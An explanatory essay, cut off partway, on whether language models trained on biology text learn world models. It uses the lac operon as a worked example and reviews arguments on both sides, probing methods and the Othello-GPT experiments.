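# Do language models trained on scientific text learn world models of biology, and how can the claim be tested?

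## What it means for a language model to have a world model of biology

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. A world model is a network's internal representation of a system's states and how they change, which the network uses to produce its outputs. Training exposes language models to a great deal of text about biology, but researchers disagree about whether the models acquire a world model of cells, genes and organisms or learn only how biologists write.

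Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a well-known advocate of the optimistic position. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes him as saying that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that predicts text well learns about the world behind it. Other researchers answer that language models mostly retrieve, approximately, what they stored during training. Testing either position requires understanding how these models learn, what a "state" of a biological system is, and how strong a claim it is to say that a model has a "world model".

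### How prediction training works

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a training text it reads the true tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then incurs a penalty, the loss, which depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, write the average loss over a text of T tokens as

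$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the true next token, and $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability the model gave it after reading the first $t$ tokens.

Suppose a biology abstract contains the sentence "Cells grown on lactose without glucose showed high expression of the lac operon." After "showed", the true next token is "high". If the model gives "high" a probability of 0.6, its loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whereas a probability of 0.1 would give a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss slightly, and repeats this across the whole body of text. No one has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

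The formula has no term for biology. It gives the word "the" after "expression of" the same weight as "high", although only "high" depends on how sugars affect the cell. A model can lower its loss at "high" by learning how the operon works, or by learning which words usually come next in similar sentences.

In masked prediction, training hides some of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. In the example, the context would include "expression of the lac operon" as well as the words about lactose and glucose. A masked model can therefore often infer a hidden token from consequences that the text mentions later. The models behind chatbots, such as GPT and Claude, predict from left to right, so they have to predict a result from only the text before it.

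While a network processes an input, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a particular token, text, gene or cell. It typically contains hundreds to thousands of numbers, according to *AI for Biologists*, a review of biological models (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026). Inputs with similar properties get similar embeddings, but a person cannot interpret the numbers directly because a single number may mix several properties. If a language model represents the state of a cell while reading about it, that representation must be in the activations.

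### Text about biology and measurements of biology

Models are trained on two kinds of biological data that are easy to confuse. The first is text, such as abstracts, papers, textbooks and web pages. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example of training data, includes articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The second is measurements written out as sequences. A DNA model takes nucleotides as input and a protein model takes amino acids, so a protein of 300 amino acids becomes 300 tokens. For Geneformer, a model of single cells, the input is a list of a cell's genes ranked by how strongly the cell expresses them.

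Models trained on scientific text and models trained on biological data can share a training method. The protein model ProGen2 predicts the next token, as a chatbot's underlying model does, while another protein model, ESM2, uses masked prediction. Text and biological data differ in how they relate to the organism. A sentence in an abstract states a researcher's conclusion about the lac operon. A genome database holds only the operon's DNA letters, and a cell measurement shows only which genes were active at the time.

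Cai and colleagues stress that text records language directly, whereas biological data are indirect measurements of an underlying system, shaped by the instruments and by what researchers chose to study. Any fluent reader can check a sentence's grammar, but nobody knows most of the rules by which DNA or protein sequences work, so when a sequence model scores well, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a general principle or a shortcut that happens to work. Protein models also train on fewer tokens. ESM3, among the largest, trained on about 771 billion, compared with 15 trillion for the language model Llama 3, although a token of protein and a token of English do not carry comparable information.

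Text is also limited, because it contains only what somebody has written down. We therefore can't infer from a protein model's predictions of the effects of mutations that a chatbot learned the same thing from abstracts, or judge protein models by how fluently a chatbot explains protein folding.

### A system small enough to write out

The lac operon is a group of neighbouring genes that let the bacterium *Escherichia coli* take up and digest lactose. The cell switches these genes on and off together. A protein called the repressor blocks them by binding to the DNA. When lactose is present, the cell converts some of it into a molecule that binds to the repressor, which then releases the DNA. High expression also requires a second protein, an activator, which is inactive while glucose, the cell's preferred food, is available.

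A simplified version of this system has three yes/no inputs: whether lactose is present, whether glucose is present, and whether a researcher has deleted the repressor gene. In this version, expression is high only when glucose is absent and either lactose is present or the repressor gene has been deleted. Real expression is graded and never quite zero.

| Lactose present | Glucose present | Repressor gene deleted | Expression | Reason |
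|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | low | the repressor blocks the genes |
| yes | no | no | **high** | lactose removes the repressor |
| no | no | yes | **high** | there is no repressor |
| yes | no | yes | **high** | there is no repressor |
| no | yes | no | low | repressor in place, activator idle |
| yes | yes | no | low | activator idle |
| no | yes | yes | low | activator idle |
| yes | yes | yes | low | activator idle |

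Expression is high in 3 of the 8 combinations. A good score on this table can be weak evidence of a world model, because the crude rule "high if there is no glucose, otherwise low" gets 7 of the 8 rows right while ignoring lactose and the repressor. Deleting the repressor gene changes the outcome in only one of the four sugar conditions, the one with neither sugar, so a quiz that omits that condition cannot test whether a model has captured the repressor's effect. Large models can hold many such crude rules. According to an article in Quanta Magazine, enough of them together can produce nearly perfect answers to familiar questions without any coherent model, but the answers become less reliable when conditions change slightly.

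### Defining a world model

Researchers do not agree on what the term means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, begins from the lack of any consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. For testing purposes the most useful definition is a spare one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define a postulated world model as a state space $\Phi$ together with a mapping $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. Data fit the world model if every output $y$ depends on the input only through its state:

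$$y = g(\phi(x))$$

For the lac operon, the inputs are descriptions of bacterial cultures, the states are the eight combinations in the table, and $g$ is the expression column. "Cells with lactose and no glucose" and "a culture that has used up its glucose but still has lactose" describe the same state if the repressor gene is unaltered in both, so they must receive the same answer. Changing the wording or the order of the facts must not change the answer. The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues built on this definition, tests how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task.

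The state space is postulated, meaning that the researcher chooses it. Two states, high and low, would be enough to describe how strongly the operon is expressed now, but not to predict how its expression will change. Suppose one culture has lactose and an intact repressor, another has no lactose and is missing the repressor gene, and neither has glucose. Both express the operon strongly. If they are moved to a medium with neither sugar, expression falls in the first culture but stays high in the second. A state has to include whatever determines what happens next, which here includes whether the repressor is intact.

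The definition is trivial to satisfy unless the state space is chosen carefully. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every left-to-right language model fits the formalism of world models if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token. This construction makes every language model a world model of its own text, but it does not support a claim about biology, because it treats two wordings of the same experiment as different states.

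Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its outputs, because the internals of large networks are hard to interpret and what researchers find there may not match how the network behaves on new data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, look at the internals instead. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations, such as a linear one, recovers a simplified description of the world that produced the input. They don't rely on outputs alone because a program could perfectly predict the next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a stored table, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Both worries seem right, which suggests that neither outputs nor internals are enough evidence alone.

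Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as learned only if a function as simple as the one that reads it from the network could not read it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding that map inside a network may show nothing about what the network did.

The lac operon shows how easily this goes wrong. If L, G and D stand for the three inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, expression is high exactly when L + D − 2G is at least 1. So when a description states all three facts outright, a weighted sum of its words can get the entire table right. A test of the network itself needs descriptions from which the facts must be inferred.

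Biology also needs a place for what experimenters do. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research*, give a form with three parts. The model infers a hidden state $z_t$ from all observations up to time $t$. It predicts the next state from the present state, an intervention $a_t$ and the context $c$, and then predicts the next observation from that next state:

$$z_t = f(O_{\le t}), \qquad p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, c), \qquad p(o_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}, c)$$

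For a culture with lactose, no glucose and an intact repressor gene, the intervention might be adding glucose. The next state then has both sugars, and the next observation is low expression. The context includes factors such as strain and temperature. Wang and colleagues propose this as a goal and think current biomedical AI mostly models correlations.

Research abstracts often give the starting condition, then what the researchers did, then what they saw. This order lends some support to the suggestion in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that next-token prediction on diverse enough data may implicitly teach a model about actions and dynamics. But that paper's evidence for internal world representations comes from networks trained on game moves, and nobody can list the states of a cell the way anyone can write down the state of a game. *A Definition and Roadmap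 for World Models* describes biological states that span molecular networks, cells, tissues and whole organisms. Li and colleagues also suspect that a general-purpose system will at best contain local world models, which work on some kinds of input and not on others. The claim that a language model has a world model of biology should therefore be made separately for each biological system.

### Three claims of rising strength

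People who say that a language model "knows biology" may be making any of three claims, which correspond roughly to the levels of a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT. Mitchell explains the scale with models of the solar system. A map shows where the planets are, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving parts) shows how their positions change, and a gravitational simulator can also compute what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

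The weakest claim is that the model has **relational knowledge**, meaning that it stores which biological entities are associated with each other. That is enough to name the enzyme that digests lactose or to complete the phrase "the lac repressor binds the lac operator". The stored relations may even have a direction, such as "lactose induces the operon" and "glucose represses it". But in a culture with both sugars, these two effects oppose each other, and a list of pairs isn't enough to determine which is stronger.

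**A state model** represents the current state and updates it correctly. For example, a text might describe cells that start on glucose alone, a researcher who adds lactose, and the cells using up the glucose some hours later. Expression is low at the start, stays low after the researcher adds lactose, and is high at the end. The text mentions both sugars throughout, so a model cannot determine expression by association and has to track which sugar is left. A state model does this for all eight combinations, however the text words them. It may still handle only the kinds of change that its training texts describe.

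**A causal model** predicts what interventions do, including interventions that no training text described. Suppose a language model has read about lactose, glucose and the repressor's position on the DNA, but never about a deleted repressor gene. If it represents the repressor as a removable block, it can work out that the deletion raises expression when both sugars are absent and changes nothing when glucose is present. It can also predict the results of two interventions that can't be answered by memorising the table's eight rows. Damaging the DNA site where the repressor binds has the same effect as deleting the repressor gene, and altering the repressor so that it no longer responds to lactose keeps expression low in every sugar condition.

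A causal model must also distinguish causes from signs. Microbiologists often add a compound called X-gal, which one of the operon's enzymes turns blue. Blue colonies therefore tend to have high expression, and a state model can reasonably infer one from the other. A causal model must also predict that dyeing a colony blue will not switch the operon on.

In this third claim, "causal" describes the biology. Li and colleagues use the word to mean that a network's representation influences its output, which could be true even if the network represented the biology incorrectly. The lac operon can illustrate the third claim but not test it, because textbooks have covered its mutants for decades, and a language model that answers every question above correctly may be remembering the answers.

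## Arguments for and against learning biology from text

Researchers argued about whether a network could learn biology from text long before they had good ways to test it. Several arguments on both sides are sound within limits, but they support a different conclusion about cells from the one people usually draw.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Sutskever gave the best-known version of the optimistic argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He granted that prediction is statistics, but argued that a model must capture what in the world produces the statistics of text in order to compress them.

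According to this argument, a model that predicts text well must capture whatever makes one continuation more likely than another. In a paper about the lac operon, the cell's behaviour makes "high" a more likely next word than "low", so a model that predicts such papers well would have to capture that behaviour.

An online note, *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, records Sutskever's example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the criminal. A reader who can name the criminal has presumably followed the plot. The example is persuasive because a novelist plants enough clues to identify the criminal. The opening sentences of a biology abstract often don't give enough information to work out the result, which is why the experiment was needed.

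The first premise holds in the limit. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies with which each token follows each context, so a crude rule can't predict perfectly if the text departs from it anywhere. But real models stop short of the limit, and learning a piece of biology may reduce the loss very little. Suppose a training set consists of 1,000 passages about the operon, each 100 tokens long, and only one describes a culture that has neither sugar and lacks the repressor gene. In that passage, a model that doesn't account for the missing gene gives the correct word, "high", a probability of 0.05, and a model that does gives it 0.95. The second model's loss is 2.94 lower at that token, but only about 0.00003 lower per token when averaged over the whole set. A model could also achieve the same reduction by memorising the passage.

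The premise that the cell's behaviour produces the words in a paper is harder to accept, because those words depend on the cell only through what somebody measured, believed and published.

Some biologists reject the link between prediction and understanding. De Lorenzo (2024), in *The principle of uncertainty in biology*, writes that machine learning now lets people go straight to applications without understanding the underlying principles. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately, though other researchers found that it had not improved understanding of the biochemistry behind folding. These examples are weaker evidence against learned world models than they seem, because they concern what people understand, and a network might represent a mechanism that nobody has managed to extract from it.

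In a second, later interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). This is compatible with his argument about perfect prediction, but it makes that argument a poor guide to what existing models have learned.

### What language can express

Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for biologists, bases his argument on the data rather than the training method in his January 2025 essay *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*. He asks whether a foundation model trained on molecular data could have made three recent discoveries published in *Science* and *Nature*. In one, mouse melanoma cells release a lipid that stops one kind of immune cell (monocytes) from activating another (CD8+ T cells). A protein model turns one sequence into another, and a virtual cell model turns a cell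 state and a drug into a new cell state. Neither format can represent a lipid from one cell changing how a second cell affects a third.

Rodriques worries that every discovery may need its own representation. Apart from an atom-by-atom model of the whole organism, natural language is the only medium he knows of that is regular enough for machine learning and flexible enough for all of biology. He concludes that discovery in biology requires it.

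Rodriques is probably right about what language can express, but that doesn't mean a model learns the biology by reading, because false claims are as easy to write as true ones. "The lipid prevents activation" and "the lipid promotes activation" are equally grammatical. A fixed format also has an advantage that Rodriques doesn't discuss. The lac operon table needs an entry in every row, whereas a review article can omit the combinations that nobody has tried. Rodriques doesn't propose relying on text alone, since the agents he describes run AlphaFold and DNA analysis tools as well as searching the literature.

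Another strength of text is that it can report the results of interventions, which matters for the strongest of the three claims, the causal model. Richens and Everitt discuss the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which even complete knowledge of statistical associations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Suppose the expression of genes A and B rises and falls together across thousands of undisturbed cells. A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may control both. Observing more undisturbed cells won't settle which, but a paper can do so in two sentences if it reports that deleting A silences B and that deleting B leaves A unchanged.

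A language model learns passively, but much of its training text describes interventions and their outcomes. This is a good argument against the view that a system must do experiments to learn causes. How much the model can learn about causes this way depends on which interventions researchers tried and which outcomes they reported.

### Theorems about capable agents

Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers come closest to proving that capable systems need world models. They concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. Each proof shows how to reconstruct a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

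Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Then somebody intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide again without retraining. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected payoff falls below the best possible expected payoff.

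If regret is zero for every mixture of local interventions (changes to a variable that do not depend on the values of the others), the agent's choices determine the whole graph of variables that influence the payoff, along with its probabilities. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions. If regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

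A bet on the lac operon shows how an agent's choices can reveal a causal model. The agent bets on "high" or "low" expression in a culture with neither sugar, and wins a fixed sum if it is right. The experimenter deletes the repressor gene with probability p, and tells the agent p but not whether the gene was deleted. Suppose expression is high in a fraction θ of the deletion mutants and in no other cells. The best policy is to switch from "low" to "high" when pθ passes one half. If an agent following this policy switches at p = 0.625, we can infer that θ is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The proof uses switching points like this one for every variable.

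A text predictor meets some of the theorem's conditions, since its predictions don't affect the environment and the best prediction depends on how the environment behaves. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee the most important condition, low regret under interventions, because it minimizes loss on text from the same sources. Richens and Everitt add that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one.

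Another problem is that a text predictor is scored on published words. Its score depends on authors, instruments and journals as well as genes, but not on events in a cell that never affected a published word. Even a predictor that met every condition would therefore have a causal model of how biology papers are produced, which would include the cell only as far as it affects what the papers say.

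The theorem is more useful as a standard for testing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A language model that predicted how cells behave equally well without trial and error, over a wide enough range of interventions, would have to have learned the corresponding biology.

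Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state in full, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ means that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

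$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals. With only 2 sub-goals the bound is 0.75, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 0.5. For rare transitions, the bound can be large relative to the probability. If P = 0.01, the bound at 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the transition's probability, so the agent could succeed even if its model gave the transition zero probability.

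In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

They also prove that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Similarly, *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes how a neutrophil, a common type of white blood cell, catches bacteria with no nervous system and no world model. It has one goal and gets constant feedback, which it uses to keep correcting its course.

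Pretraining looks more like the immediate case than the long-range one, because the loss scores each prediction as soon as it is made, and the prediction never changes the text the model is given next. The comparison isn't exact, since a language model outputs probabilities and not just a choice. But these are probabilities of words, so an outsider could use them to recover the trivial world model of text in *From Tokens to States*, not a model of cells.

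Chatbots trained further on long tasks, such as repairing software, are closer to the kind of agent the theorem describes. But the theorem would only imply that they have a model of the environment in which they succeed, so success with software wouldn't show that they have a model of cells. Cells also don't fit the theorem's conditions well, because nobody observes a cell's full state, a dead cell doesn't come back, and a growing population evolves, so the probabilities governing it change over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses environments that the agent observes only in part, which removes the first of these obstacles.

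The result about interventions is the only one of the two that bears on the full causal claim. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It would need to know this to adapt to interventions on those variables.

### Words without things

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the classic argument against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation, because it sees only the forms.

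Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages well enough to pass for one of them. When an islander facing an angry bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because nothing on the cable connected the words to real bears or sticks.

A world model, as defined earlier, doesn't require meaning in this sense. A network could learn all eight rows of the lac operon table without connecting the words "lactose" and "glucose" to the actual sugars, as long as the text records how the words relate to each other. It would answer questions about the operon correctly but be unable to recognise lactose in a flask. The objection is stronger where the text doesn't determine the structure. If papers described two genes in exactly parallel terms, a reader could not tell how the genes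 differ, though one measurement might reveal it. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning if its training data also connected the text to the world.

A related objection appeals to how people learn. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), human language builds on world models people have already acquired by interacting with their surroundings. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, raises a similar objection to language models as a route to human-level intelligence. DZone's *why machines still struggle to understand us* quotes him as saying that "a house cat has much more common sense" than any language model. LeCun instead proposes a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions, largely from sensory data.

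These objections are stronger for kitchens than for operons, because biologists can't handle a repressor protein directly and learn about it from texts, diagrams and instruments. Biologists do have a bodily sense of blocking and releasing things, which a text-trained model lacks, and this may help them see that a damaged binding site has the same effect as a missing repressor. But LeCun's conclusion is about intelligence in general, and a system with less common sense than a cat could still have a correct model of one bacterial operon.

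*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has picked up correlations between causal statements in text and has not reasoned about causes. The objection applies directly to biology, because biology texts contain causal statements such as "deleting the repressor raises expression", and some of these tend to appear with others. Richens and Everitt cite the paper as one side of an open debate about how models reach high scores on causal reasoning benchmarks.

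Under the conjecture, a language model could still predict many results correctly by applying patterns from text, without a causal model of biology. From thousands of papers about other genes, it could learn that deleting a repressor usually raises the expression of its target. It could then apply this pattern to a gene it has never read about, and would often be right. In the lac operon, however, the pattern fails in the three sugar conditions where deleting the repressor doesn't change expression. Such exceptions can therefore distinguish a model that relies on textual patterns from one that has learned a causal model, but only if no training text describes them.

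### Are living systems too complex to infer?

*Why machines don't speak biology* (2026) criticises hopes for universal AI models of biology. It argues that living systems are evolved and emergent, so their behaviour can't be inferred from their parts alone, and a model that learns only the parts will miss that behaviour. The article proposes grounding AI in canonical biological processes and building world models from data. It therefore objects to a way of building models, not to the idea of a biological world model.

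Even the lac operon has some emergent behaviour. One of its genes codes for the pump that brings lactose into the cell, so a cell that has already switched the operon on takes up more lactose and tends to keep the operon on. When researchers replace lactose with an artificial compound that the cell can take up but not digest, two genetically identical cells in the same medium can end up with the operon on in one and off in the other, depending on their history. No single part behaves like this, but biologists can work out the behaviour from the parts and their interactions, so the argument depends heavily on the phrase "parts alone".

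The objection is therefore stronger against models trained only on DNA or protein sequences than against models trained on papers, because papers describe interactions, whole cells and whole animals, as Rodriques's three examples do.

*The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* makes a far more radical claim, that biology lies beyond the limits of computation. If that were true, no AI system could model an organism, whatever data it was trained on. The claim is hard to reconcile with how well simple calculations work for small systems such as the operon. The article also quotes the physiologist Denis Noble's more modest view that "there is no privileged level of causation", which means that causes act at every scale and a description at any one scale leaves something out.

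### The literature and the cell

A difficulty remains even if every argument in favour of text succeeds. Let s stand for the true state of the cells in an experiment, r for the record of what the researchers measured, concluded and decided to report, and w for the words of the paper. If the cells affect the words only through the record, then

$$p(w \mid r, s) = p(w \mid r)$$

Anything in the cell that leaves the record unchanged also leaves the text unchanged, and no amount of training on text can reveal it.

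Much of biology is never recorded. Researchers keep returning to genes that others have already studied, partly because the tools and background knowledge exist, and later researchers have measured the effects of this imbalance inside trained models. Instruments also limit what can be recorded. Plesa notes that the broadest way to examine a neutrophil measures some 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. Tools can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things, but none does all three. Plesa writes that, in practice, researchers have come to equate a cell's state with the genes it is using at the moment, because that is what they can measure.

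Researchers also know things that they don't write down, such as which faint band on a gel to ignore. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins illustrates this kind of judgement with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. He points out that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas the astronomers first had to decide which observations were data and which were noise. Papers mostly report the outcome of such decisions. Collins also argues that AI couldn't make a genuine discovery without belonging to a community of scientists, but that claim is stronger than what papers leave out can support.

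The published record is a biased sample of experimental results. Suppose researchers delete 1,000 genes, one at a time, to see which deletions raise the expression of a target gene, and 100 of them really do. The experiment detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases, so it produces 125 positive results (80 true and 45 false) and 875 negative ones. If journals publish every positive result but only one in five negative results, the literature contains 125 positive reports and 175 negative ones.

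A perfect predictor of this literature assigns "raised expression" a probability of 125/300, or 42%, while a perfect model of the cell assigns it 10%. The table compares their average loss on the published reports and on the true effects of all 1,000 deletions.

| Model | Probability of "raised" | Loss on the papers | Loss on the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the literature | 42% | **0.68** | 0.57 |
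| Predicts the cell | 10% | 1.02 | **0.33** |

Training on papers favours the model that is worse at biology. More text from the same journals would only make the 42% estimate more precise.

Predicting the literature accurately also means reproducing its errors. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. A perfect predictor of the text published on the subject before 1956 would have given the number as 48, and predicting 46 would have made it less accurate at predicting that text.

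Defenders of Sutskever's argument can reply that a sufficiently good predictor might represent both the cell and the habits of journals, as an experienced biologist does, and combine them to predict papers. A user could then ask it for the truth about the cell rather than a typical sentence. Sutskever suggested something like this to Patel when he said that a good enough network could extrapolate to what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists.

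Whether a model could do this depends on what can be inferred from the text. In the example, the same mix of papers would also appear if 49% of the deletions had a real effect and journals published every result, since 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.05 × 0.51 is again about 0.42. Counts of published results therefore can't show whether 10% or 49% of deletions have a real effect. Other texts might, such as replication studies, screens that list every negative result, and papers on publication bias. These are plentiful for heavily studied systems like the lac operon but scarce for many other genes.

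## Reading and editing a model's internal state in board games

It is much easier to check whether a network represents the state of a board game than the state of a cell, because the rules and the moves so far determine the board position exactly. Researchers can train a network on lists of moves alone, then compare its activations with the true board at any point in a game. Othello is the most closely studied example.

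In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. The list of moves gives only the squares where players put discs, so a network that predicts legal moves has to compute the colours or some substitute for them.

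### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To test whether the activations encode the board, researchers run the trained network on many games and save its activations at one layer after each move. They know the rules, so they can label each set of activations with the true state of a particular square, as black, white or empty. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network's weights, and test it on activations held out from training.

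The simplest probe is linear. If $x$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The matrix $W$ contains one weight per activation for each of the three states. Each state therefore gets a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. A two-layer probe first computes a set of intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (a step called ReLU), and only then takes the final weighted sums:

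$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,x))$$

The extra layer lets the probe detect combinations that no weighted sum can, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

### Why a good score is ambiguous

A probe may predict a property accurately because the network has computed that property, or because the probe computes it from other information in the network. If a network only stored the moves of an Othello game, a powerful enough probe could still compute the board from them.

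Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 labels at random, and that word kept its label wherever it appeared. These random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task:

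$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. We can therefore infer much less about ELMo from its part-of-speech score. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

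*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best control model just memorises a list. On that view, selectivity mostly measures how well a probe can memorise words, and memorising is only one way a probe can go wrong. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to somebody who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to learn more to extract the labels, even if it ends up just as accurate.

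A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict when activation patching will work. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In that paper, patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning than with later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it in all 50 cases.

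In Othello the comparable shortcut is the move number, since the board fills up at a steady rate. Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some information about the moves, and the probe's score on it shows how much of the board the probe can recover when the network has learned nothing.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer GPT model, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, and its initial weights did not encode which squares are adjacent. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. They trained another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 human championship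 games and kept the rest for validation.

On new games, the synthetic version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the synthetic version had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. This rules out memorising whole games but not small patterns of discs, because the same patterns almost certainly appear in games with the other three openings.

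Li and colleagues then trained probes for all 64 squares. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes did better, but their error rate never fell below 20%, and they did nearly as well on an untrained network. Two-layer probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer for the version trained on synthetic games, and a later result from a different way of labelling the squares.

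| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 25.4% | **1.7%** |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 63% | **0.4%** |

The untrained column is the most informative part of the two-layer probe results. If these probes could compute the board from a scrambled record of the moves, they should have done so on the untrained network too. But the control isn't conclusive, because training might organise the record of moves in a way that makes the board easier for a probe to compute, without the model computing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in the case of Othello-GPT, the probe may have computed the board instead of the model.

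Telling empty squares from occupied ones is also too easy to count as evidence of a world model. A square becomes occupied when somebody plays there and stays occupied for the rest of the game, so a linear function of the list of moves can make the distinction. Recovering the colours of the discs is the meaningful test, because they depend on the order of the moves and on which discs each move trapped.

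### Editing the board

Even a perfect probe shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match.

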